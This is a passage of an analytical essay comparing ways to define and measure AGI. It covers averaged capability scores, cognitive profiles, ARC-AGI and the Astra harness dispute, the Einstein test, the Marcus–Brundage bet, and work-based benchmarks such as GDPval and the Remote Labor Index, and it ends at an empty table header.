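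Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an arithmetic mean lets brilliance in some areas cancel out helplessness in others, whereas general intelligence needs adequate ability in all of them. Fourati's alternative starts from a family of averages:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s values are the domain scores, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. Fourati takes the average result over all values of p from −1 to 1. The even system gets 60% throughout, and so 60% overall. The uneven one gets 60% when p is 1, 36% when p is 0.5, and nothing once p reaches 0, which comes to about 16% overall. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. (Fourati used a slightly different total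 for GPT-5, 58% instead of 57%.)

Fourati supports the lower figures by pointing out that they are closer to the two models' results on hard reasoning benchmarks, including the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves is not a percentage of human ability, and someone else could pick benchmarks that happen to match the higher figures.

The measure is also very sensitive to zeros. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0% to 1%, which no user would notice, its arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a percentage point, but its coherence score would jump from 24% to about 36%. A deaf adult with 0% for auditory processing and 100% in the other nine domains would score less than 40%, though nobody would doubt her general intelligence.

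Still, Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of the objection. They compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, and warn that a system that scored 90% overall but 0% for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores as well as the total.

A system can score 100% on any of these averages only by scoring 100% in every domain, so the choice of average doesn't change what it takes to reach AGI. The measured distance between GPT-5 and AGI does depend on the average, and so does any extrapolation from it. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through their arithmetic averages reaches 100% in early 2029, while one through their coherence scores reaches it in 2036. Neither date is a reliable forecast, because two points are far too few, there's no particular reason to expect a straight line,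 and the choice of average alone moves the date by seven years.

*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a minimum score for each family of abilities instead of an average across them. A system reaches a level only if it meets every minimum. Somebody would still have to choose the minimums, but if they were 50% in each domain, the even system would pass and the uneven one would fail.

### DeepMind's cognitive profile

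The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 has no total score. Some of its authors, including Shane Legg, had also worked on Levels of AGI, and this is their attempt to supply the measurements which that framework lacked. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
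- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight at once.

An evaluation has three stages. First, the system does a wide range of tasks, each aimed at a particular faculty. Developers must not have seen the tasks, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to the same tools. The sample should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to an American high-school degree). Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. For example, a system might be at the 95th percentile for reasoning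 and the 20th for learning.

Burnell and colleagues discuss three possible profiles. They expect a system below the human median in one or more of the ten faculties to struggle with at least some real-world tasks. A system above the median in all ten would probably do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. They don't say which profile would be AGI, and they want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions, even about the third.

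The gap between the second and third profiles is large, but even the second is harder to achieve than it sounds. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be higher, but still well below half. A system slightly better than the median person at everything would therefore be more evenly capable than most people.

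How to combine the tasks within a faculty is also undecided. Simple aggregation and a statistical model that allows for difficulty could produce different percentiles. A model may give very different answers when it repeats the same task, so each percentile needs a margin of error. The biggest gap is in the tests. Burnell and colleagues found few good ones for metacognition, attention, learning or social cognition, and many of the good tests that exist are public. They announced a competition on Kaggle, a data-science website, to build the missing ones. Their paper profiles only hypothetical systems, so the framework has not yet shown how close any real model is to AGI.

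### Do human tests measure the same thing in a machine?

A psychologist giving an intelligence test can ask someone to repeat a list of digits and learn something about how they will cope with tasks that have little to do with digits, because studies of many people have found that these abilities go together. The same inference may not work for software. GPT-4 got full marks for textual working memory and zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which would be a very odd combination in a person.

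Morris and colleagues had warned about this in 2023. They thought an AGI benchmark might use psychological tests, but only after someone had checked that the tests suited computers, since many might not measure what they were meant to. Hendrycks and colleagues reply in part by citing two 2024 studies, which found that many capabilities of AI systems rise with the computing power used to train them. That suggests that abilities are correlated across models, as they are across people, but it doesn't show that a particular test isolates the same ability in both.

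The two camps disagree most clearly about memory. Suppose a model can't store anything permanently, but each morning its developers feed it the text of all its earlier conversations, so it can tell a user what they discussed yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues call this workaround a "capability contortion". They say it takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They apply the same term to web search when it makes up for unreliable recall.

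Burnell and colleagues would judge the system by what it can do, regardless of how it does it. They point out that the division between short-term and long-term memory describes human brains and may not apply to AI, so they would test how much a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately. The model in the example could do well on such a test even if a strict evaluator gave it little or no credit for long-term storage. However, they see a problem with search, because if a model looks up the date of a battle, the test has measured its ability to search. To address this, they would give the human participants the same tools.

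The second approach seems better for predicting what a system can do at work, just as it makes sense to test a model together with its harness. The first is more useful for identifying tasks on which the workaround will fail. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about tasks that last for weeks, a long enough test should reveal the weakness under either approach.

### The choice of tasks and weights

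GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 28 of the 70 for everything else. Its total therefore depends heavily on how much those three domains count. GPT-5 would get 68% if they made up half the score instead of 30%, and 46% if they made up a tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to prioritize breadth, and they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

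The choice of tasks still matters when a system gets full marks, although weighting and averaging no longer do. Both teams started from research on human cognition but produced different lists. Hendrycks and colleagues made speed one of their ten domains, and GPT-5 lost seven points on it. Burnell and colleagues left speed out of their ten faculties and would measure it separately, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. A slow system could therefore have AGI-level results on their list but not on Hendrycks and colleagues' list. Burnell and colleagues also made attention and metacognition separate faculties, which Hendrycks and colleagues did not.

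A mathematical version of this objection is that general ability does not exist in the abstract. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget of time and computing power. Without all of these, the claim "this system is an AGI" is undefined rather than false. Majumdar also argues that a system can stop counting as an AGI after a tiny change in the mix of tasks, if the change adds more of the tasks it fails.

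The first point seems right, and the frameworks above are attempts to fill in those blanks. The second is a minor concern, at least for average scores. If scores run from 0% to 100%, replacing one task in every hundred can change the average by at most one percentage point, which affects whether a system passes only if it is close to the pass mark. Majumdar's further result is that no computable procedure can certify AGI without ever making a mistake. The same type of argument applies to almost any interesting claim about what a program does, and engineers still test software, accepting some chance of error.

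Morris and colleagues concede that nobody can list everything a general intelligence should be able to do, so they propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks. One ordinary task that people can do and the system can't is enough to challenge a claim of AGI. If testers keep trying and find only obscure failures, they can treat the system as general for practical purposes. This works well for catching false claims, but it makes the date of arrival unclear, since a system could qualify in March and fail in June when someone thinks of a better task.

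### Which humans?

The frameworks compare systems with different people: skilled adults, a well-educated adult, or a sample of people who finished secondary school. This choice can change a system's rating by several levels. For example, if 20 of 1,000 adults can translate Finnish and a system translates it better than 12 of them, the system is at the 60th percentile of skilled adults, which is rated Competent. But it also outperforms the 980 adults who know no Finnish, so it is above the 99th percentile of the whole group. The choice matters less for tests of attention or reasoning, which nearly everyone can attempt.

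A different problem with the "well-educated adult" is that this person may not exist. Hendrycks and colleagues' sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the aims of the Congress of Vienna and a calculus integral, and many people with good degrees would get at least one wrong. They explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the areas tested, not just anyone with a college degree. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing efforts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Giving the same tests to a few hundred graduates would be a cheap way to find out what GPT-5's score of 57% means. If the graduates averaged 85%, GPT-5 would look closer to human level than it does now.

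Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested how such choices affect the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Judged on evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held up under only one of five families of definition, the one that counts performance on tasks. It failed under Levels of AGI, the Hendrycks score, and a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The economic definitions gave no clear answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the details could easily differ with another scorer. But the claim's wording makes it sound stronger than it is, because "many cognitive tasks" is a much lower bar than the versatility that "a well-educated adult" brings to mind.

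The DeepMind researchers compare AI with humans using levels or percentiles rather than a single threshold, so a reader who thinks AGI means matching the median adult and one who thinks it means matching the 99th percentile can use the same results. This is sensible for measurement, but anyone forecasting when AGI will arrive still has to choose a threshold.

Hendrycks himself has argued against relying on such a line. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang seven months before the AGI score appeared, says there is "no clear finish line" for AGI because different abilities arrive at different times. They wanted policymakers to watch instead for particular dangerous abilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. This is compatible with the score, since Hendrycks and colleagues also say that some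 dangerous kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. A model that can't form lasting memories might still be very good at breaking into computers, so a government that waited for a score of 100% could act far too late.

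## Which single tests have been proposed, and what did passing them show?

A single test that a system either passes or fails avoids arguments about how to weight and average scores. AI systems have passed the best-known test of this kind, the Turing test, and one has scored 99.9% on a much newer one, ARC-AGI-3. The people running the tests did not conclude in either case that AGI had arrived.

### The Turing test

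The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed his "imitation game" in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. If interrogators can't reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing thought the conversation could range over almost any subject, which would make the game a very general measure of intelligence.

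Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this three-party version with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays study participants. Each interrogator chatted with a person and an AI side by side for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The AI systems were three language models and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. In some rounds, GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1 also had instructions to play a particular character. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI over the person.

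| AI system | Students | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If the interrogators had guessed at random, every system would have won about half its games. ELIZA was included to rule that out, and it lost badly. GPT-4.5 in character won significantly more than 50% of its games with both groups, so interrogators found it more convincing than the actual humans. Llama's pass is less certain because its 45% among the students was not significantly below half, but with only 108 games the true rate could be from about 36% to 55%.

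The model played a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old. Its instructions were to leave out full stops, keep most replies under five words and not pretend to know much about the world. The model did best when it hid its abilities in this way. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human.

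Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems, not how intelligent it is. They reasonably doubt that the models won through tricks alone, because in every game the model had to seem more human than a real person who was also trying to seem human. But the median game lasted eight messages, which is enough to judge someone's tone and far too few to find out whether they could learn a job. The experiment is good evidence that a model can replace a person in a short chat, which matters for customer service and fraud.

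### Making coffee and earning a degree

Two informally proposed tests involve more than conversation. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested seeing whether a machine could go into an ordinary American home it had never seen and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the coffee maker, coffee, water and a mug, and work out which buttons to press. In Goertzel's test, a robot must enrol at a university, take classes as other students do and earn a degree.

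Neither test has an official judge, and no system is widely accepted as having passed either one. A robot that makes coffee in a kitchen its developers have prepared doesn't meet Wozniak's condition, because the difficulty is in working in an unfamiliar home. Language models do well in many university exams, but a model can pass an exam without having learned anything during the months of study that precede it.

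The coffee test has the same drawback as definitions of AGI that include robotics, since a system that could do every desk job might still fail it. A robot trained in ten thousand kitchens might also pass without being able to do anything else.

### ARC-AGI and learning efficiency

In the 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. He objects to judging intelligence by skill itself. For example, a woman who has played fifty games of chess might be a better learner than a program that has played millions, even if the program beats her.

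Chollet built a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI) to measure this, and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run it. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The tasks draw only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as symmetry or the fact that objects persist, to keep prior knowledge from helping. They contain no words or numbers that a person has to read.

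| Version | Released | What the solver must do | Human testing | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | Find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, from a few examples | About 30 seconds per task | About five years |
| 2 | March 2025 | The same, with several interacting rules | Over 400 people, about 300 seconds per task | One year until its successor |
| 3 | March 2026 | Work out an unexplained game by playing it | Ten people per game | Less than six months |

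The winner of a 2020 competition on version 1 solved about 20% of the hidden tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. According to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), performance then stayed below 20% until 2024. Making language models larger barely helped, but performance improved when systems could adapt during the test. Some entrants briefly retrained their models on each task's examples, which took the best competition scores above 50%. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models instead reasoned at length before answering.

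Version 2 kept the format and made the rules harder. The winner of its 2025 competition scored 24% under tight limits on computing power, well short of the 85% required for the grand prize. Commercial models without those limits improved rapidly, but ARC Prize came to doubt that all of this progress came from learning on the spot. It believes that developers had trained models, deliberately or not, on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. A model can generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its own successful reasoning, millions of times over, after which few of the hidden tasks would differ much from those it had trained on.

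The foundation's evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the tasks as grids of digits, and the test's instructions mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Yet Gemini's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC's colour code. This strongly suggests that its training data included ARC material, but doesn't show how much that familiarity raised its score.

### The games in version 3

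Version 3 replaced the puzzles with short games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the controls, the rules or the aim, and has to work them out by experimenting in order to win. Each game has a series of levels that build on each other. ARC Prize designed the hidden games to differ from the 25 public ones, to make it harder to train on similar games.

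Finishing a level isn't enough for full marks. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, then its score for the level is:

(h / a)²

A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and beating the baseline earns a small, capped bonus. Only moves in the game count as actions, so, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, a model can do any amount of internal computation between moves without lowering its score.

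ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would score well below 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among only the people who completed it. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

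When version 3 launched, the best model was Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with 0.5%.

### Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same hidden games.

The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models. Between moves, it discards the model's private reasoning and keeps only what the model has saved as notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own memory features. Astra's features preserve its private reasoning between moves and summarise the conversation when it gets too long.

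OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 7.8% on the hidden games. That harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

The effect on Astra was larger still. At maximum reasoning effort its score rose from 62.7% to 98.6%, and the 99.9% came from a slightly lower effort setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points more than its best score on the Standard harness. That setting should leave little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain presumably came from the summaries or the fuller history. ARC Prize didn't test them separately.

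The Standard harness is better for comparing two companies' models, because everyone gets the same conditions. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move ago. Unlike the specialised harnesses that ARC Prize had warned about, the adapter contained no strategies for these particular games. One of those specialised harnesses took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

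Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. The score also depends on how efficiently Astra played, so 62.7% isn't the share of games it solved. Astra could have earned that score by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline on each level, or by finishing most levels quickly and failing the rest.

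Live Science reports another discrepancy, first noticed by Fortune, between the 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists and the 99.9% on the published page. Two Stanford researchers saw shifting figures like these as a sign of rerunning tests to find the highest score. The suspicion matters little for this benchmark because both numbers are in ARC Prize's results, for different effort settings, and all six settings scored at least 96.7% with the adapter.

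With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI, and acknowledged that it had not. People still cost far less. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but not proof of AGI, and said it had warned at launch that even a perfect score would not be. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and a small set of possible moves, unlike the outside world. ARC Prize's definition of AGI also requires the ability to learn *any* skill that a person can, and Astra has shown only that it can learn one kind of skill very efficiently.

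Researchers also disagree about what the games measure. ARC Prize maintains in its paper that the leading models are not limited by their ability to read the grid, because they can win in the same format with the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, rather than planning, determines the scores. If that is right, some of the early failures had more to do with misreading the grid than with poor reasoning.

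### The Einstein test

Hassabis would look for discovery instead of quick learning. His proposal is to train a model only on what people knew before Einstein's breakthroughs and see whether it finds relativity. Accounts of the test give different cut-off years because Hassabis has used different ones himself:

- In July 2025 he suggested a cut-off of 1900, after which the system would have to find both special and general relativity (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*).
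- In February 2026 he chose 1911 and asked only for general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 (Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*).
- In April 2026 he said 1901 and asked for Einstein's work of 1905, including special relativity (Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*).

These tests differ greatly in difficulty. A model with a 1911 cut-off would start much closer to the answer, because by then Einstein had published special relativity and taken his first steps towards the general theory. A 1901 cut-off leaves out important work that Lorentz and Poincaré did in the next few years.

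Hassabis has also varied what he says a pass would mean. In February he said that a system that passed would be AGI. In April he said more cautiously that such systems would be "on the verge" of inventing something truly novel. In his fullest account, the 2025 interview, he treats relativity as one sign among several. He would also want a system to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, pass tens of thousands of ordinary cognitive tasks, and show no obvious flaw after a few hundred leading experts had spent a month or two looking for one. Using several signs makes more sense than relying on relativity alone, because a system could excel at physics and still be unable to follow a film.

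Mentat's *The Einstein test* describes an attempt by a hobbyist named Hla, who trained a model on about 22 billion words of old text. The model produced flashes of insight followed by muddled explanations. The result is weak evidence about AI in general because today's leading models learn from trillions of words. There may not be enough surviving text from before 1901 to train a model of that quality, in which case failing the test could reflect a shortage of training text.

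The opposite danger is that later knowledge leaks into the test. A scanned book from 1890 may contain a preface from 1950, and a library catalogue may list a revised edition under the date of the first. The organisers can also leak information through their prompts. If they give the model a puzzle about the speed of light, they tell it where to look, which nobody did for Einstein.

In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues test existing models without retraining them. They rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical vocabulary and ask the models to reconstruct the solutions. This allows them to test full-strength systems, but those systems were probably trained on the answers and may recognise them despite the rewording.

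Judging would be hard even with clean data. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* cites an 1887 experiment that failed to detect the ether, the medium that physicists thought carried light. Lorentz reconciled this result with the ether by proposing that objects moving through it shrink slightly in the direction of travel. A model that gave Lorentz's answer would have part of the mathematics of special relativity without its central idea, and judges would have to decide how much credit that deserves. They would also need to limit the number of attempts. If a model proposes a thousand theories and a physicist picks the one that matches Einstein's, the physicist has done the hardest part. The model should have to choose its own best theory and explain what that theory predicts.

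In *LLMs can’t jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, expects language models to fail for a deeper reason. Zahavy argues that they are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at deduction, but lack a way to leap to a new explanation when there is little data. The main example is general relativity, so a clean pass on the 1911 version would be strong evidence against this argument. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a broader version that could use other known breakthroughs, so that a single lucky guess would matter less.

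### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, chose ten tasks instead of one. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, they agreed that doing eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI can do eight by the end of 2027; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

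Those odds make sense for Brundage only if he thinks he has at least a 91% chance of winning. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance (Metaculus, *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). Marcus later predicted that no single system would complete more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025 (*2025 in AI predictions*).

An agreed panel of judges will decide the outcome, so the statuses below are only a reading of the closest public evidence as of October 2026.

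| Task | Status | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it accurately | Unclear | No standard test covers all of this |
| Answer questions about a new novel, beyond the literal text | Probably close | Forecasters on Metaculus gave 99% for a similar task by 2030, but Astra did worse than Sol on a test of reasoning across long documents |
| Write newspaper-quality obituaries without obvious inventions | Unclear | Astra invented facts in 4.2% of OpenAI's internal tests, but in 51% of a stricter outside test (Live Science) |
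| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Probably close | ARC-AGI-3, and Sol's win in a *Slay the Spire 2* challenge, a game newer than its training data (OpenAI) |
| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Unclear | Praise from a legal AI company that uses Astra |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Not shown | Astra scored 57.9% on a test of difficult command-line work |
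| Write a Pulitzer-level book | Not shown | No accepted example |
| Write an Oscar-level screenplay | Not shown | No accepted example |
| Make a Nobel-level discovery that changes its field | Not shown | Hassabis had seen none by April (Y Combinator); Sol has solved an old mathematical conjecture, according to OpenAI |
| Turn any published proof into a form that software can check | Unclear | The suggested standard is 20 papers out of 20 |

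To reach eight tasks, Brundage would need AI to produce a Pulitzer-level book, an Oscar-level screenplay or a Nobel-level discovery, even if it managed every other task. Very few people could do any of these, so he could lose the bet even if AI matched ordinary adults at everything on the list. The bet excludes physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Marcus and Brundage didn't want the result to depend on advances in robot hardware.

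### Who moved the goalposts?

The Turing test measured the wrong thing for identifying AGI. Critics were arguing in the 1960s that people might be poor judges of a machine's intelligence, and ELIZA soon gave them an example. People who expect AGI soon often complain that sceptics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it, but that complaint doesn't fit the Turing test very well, because the main objection is about sixty years older than the first convincing pass.

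If ARC Prize is right about the training data, systems could do well on versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI through heavy practice on one type of puzzle. This was a different weakness, and replacing those versions addressed it. The coffee and student tests could develop the same weakness if specialised kitchen robots passed the first and systems trained for exams passed the second.

The complaint is stronger against ARC-AGI as a series. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", so the designers look for whatever current systems do badly and build the next test around it. ARC Prize calls the gap it measures a moving target. No version could have established that AGI had arrived, and ARC Prize said so about version 3 in advance. A low score does show that a system isn't fully general, since it fails at something most people find easy, but it can't show that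 AGI is far away. Nobody could have predicted from the 0.5% score of March 2026 that another model would reach 99.9% by September.

ARC Prize has also relaxed one of its standards. Its original policy was to publish official scores without a special harness, but it now lists Provider Adapter results next to the Standard ones.

The Einstein test can be made harder or easier as long as its cut-off year keeps changing. If a model trained on texts up to 1911 found general relativity, a sceptic could ask for a 1900 cut-off instead and quote Hassabis in support. The bet is harder to revise because both sides agreed on the tasks and the deadline beforehand. But they have since narrowed the mathematics task to proofs that build on already formalised results, and the judges have broad discretion over the rest.

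## What would count as arrival in work and the economy?

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its performance at economically valuable work, so one way to check for it is to measure how well AI does that work. The results vary greatly with the type of work. In a test built from office tasks, professionals judge the best AI's output at least as good as a human expert's about 85% of the time. On real freelance projects, the figure is about 16%. Large companies are using more AI agents, but the number of companies reporting an effect on profits has not grown, and world output still grows at roughly 3% a year.

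### GDPval and office tasks

OpenAI made GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to measure how well AI does the tasks that employers pay professionals to do. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI picked the occupations whose workers earn the most in total, among those done mostly on a computer. Workers in the 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

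Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The average task takes an expert seven hours. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison of such tests for the research group Epoch AI, gives examples of the tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to compile a report on an insurance claim from two field investigators' notes.

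For 220 of GDPval's tasks, a second expert in the same occupation looks at the request and ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison takes over an hour. A model's score is the share of comparisons with human work that it wins or ties. When GDPval launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. The tables OpenAI published with Astra do not include GDPval.

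Ties count in the model's favour, so a model that matched the experts would score a little above 50%. If 14% of comparisons were ties, for example, it would win 43%, lose 43% and score 57%. GPT-5.5 scores well above that, so experts clearly tend to prefer its work on these tasks.

The graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a gap of two or three points between models means little. They could also sometimes guess which work came from an AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

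GDPval's tasks are also more clearly defined than the work in a real job. The prompt contains all the background, and the model hands in its work once, with no questions or corrections. The test therefore leaves out finding out what a client really wants, which an account manager often has to do first. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on conversations with coworkers, proprietary software or much unwritten knowledge, and they found that models did worse when the prompt gave less context.

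### Freelance projects that clients paid for

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from past commissions rather than tasks written for a test. They bought samples of work from freelancers, mostly through the website Upwork, along with the client's brief and input files. The 240 projects include product animations, architectural drawings, audio mixing and data analysis. The average project took the professional 29 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours.

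Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. Evaluators agreed 94% of the time, after looking at each project for 11 minutes on average. They could judge work that may have taken a week so quickly because the early failures were easy to spot. Some agents delivered corrupted files, and some delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

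The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Its share by value was lower, at 1.2% ($1,720 of a possible $143,991), because it succeeded mainly at cheap projects.

By July 2026 the best score had reached 15.8%, from Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave 16.1% for Fable 5 that month, a negligible difference.) Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard gives no margin of error, but with about 240 projects, chance could move a score of 15.8% by four or five points in either direction.

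Some of the rise comes from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the draft or the budget ran out. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others. Even the higher limit is less than the $200 median price of the human work, so the main obstacle to AI replacing these freelancers is quality rather than cost.

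The Center for AI Safety also tried using an AI judge, which would be much cheaper than human evaluators. The judge put the models in nearly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the score from human evaluators. One project shows how an AI judge can overrate the work. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude and malformed. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, which current AI does badly.

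### OSWorld 2.0 and partial credit

Office work also involves moving between programs, and the original OSWorld benchmark tested this with tasks that take a person about two minutes. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of that benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab, replaced the short tasks with 108 that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours.

In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim through an old reimbursement website. It has to follow a PDF tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, and dig an employee's details out of an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should do. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, so the agent has to notice it and ask. (A simulated user answers.)

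Trained annotators, who learned each field from tutorials, documentation and experiments with the software, produced about 90% of the tasks. The tasks are therefore realistic but less closely based on actual jobs than those in the other two tests. Software checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task, and AI judges contribute about 12% of the score.

Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page distinguishes the percentage of tasks on which an agent passes every checkpoint from the average fraction of checkpoints it passes. An expense claim that passes 26 of 27 checkpoints but has the wrong bank account scores 96% on the second measure and zero on the first. At launch, Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks and passed an average of 54.8% of the checkpoints per task.

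OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a subset of tasks that work without internet access. These scores include partial credit, so Astra's completion rate is probably a good deal lower than 72.6%. Business Standard quoted that figure alongside the charter's definition of AGI without mentioning partial credit, and a reader could easily think that Astra finished nearly three-quarters of the tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for 122 professional workflows, shows a similar gap. Astra scores 73.1% but passes only 42.6% of the tasks, and the leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% and passes 45.9%.

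### Why the scores are so far apart

| Test | Work | Human time | What counts as success | Best score at launch | Latest top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
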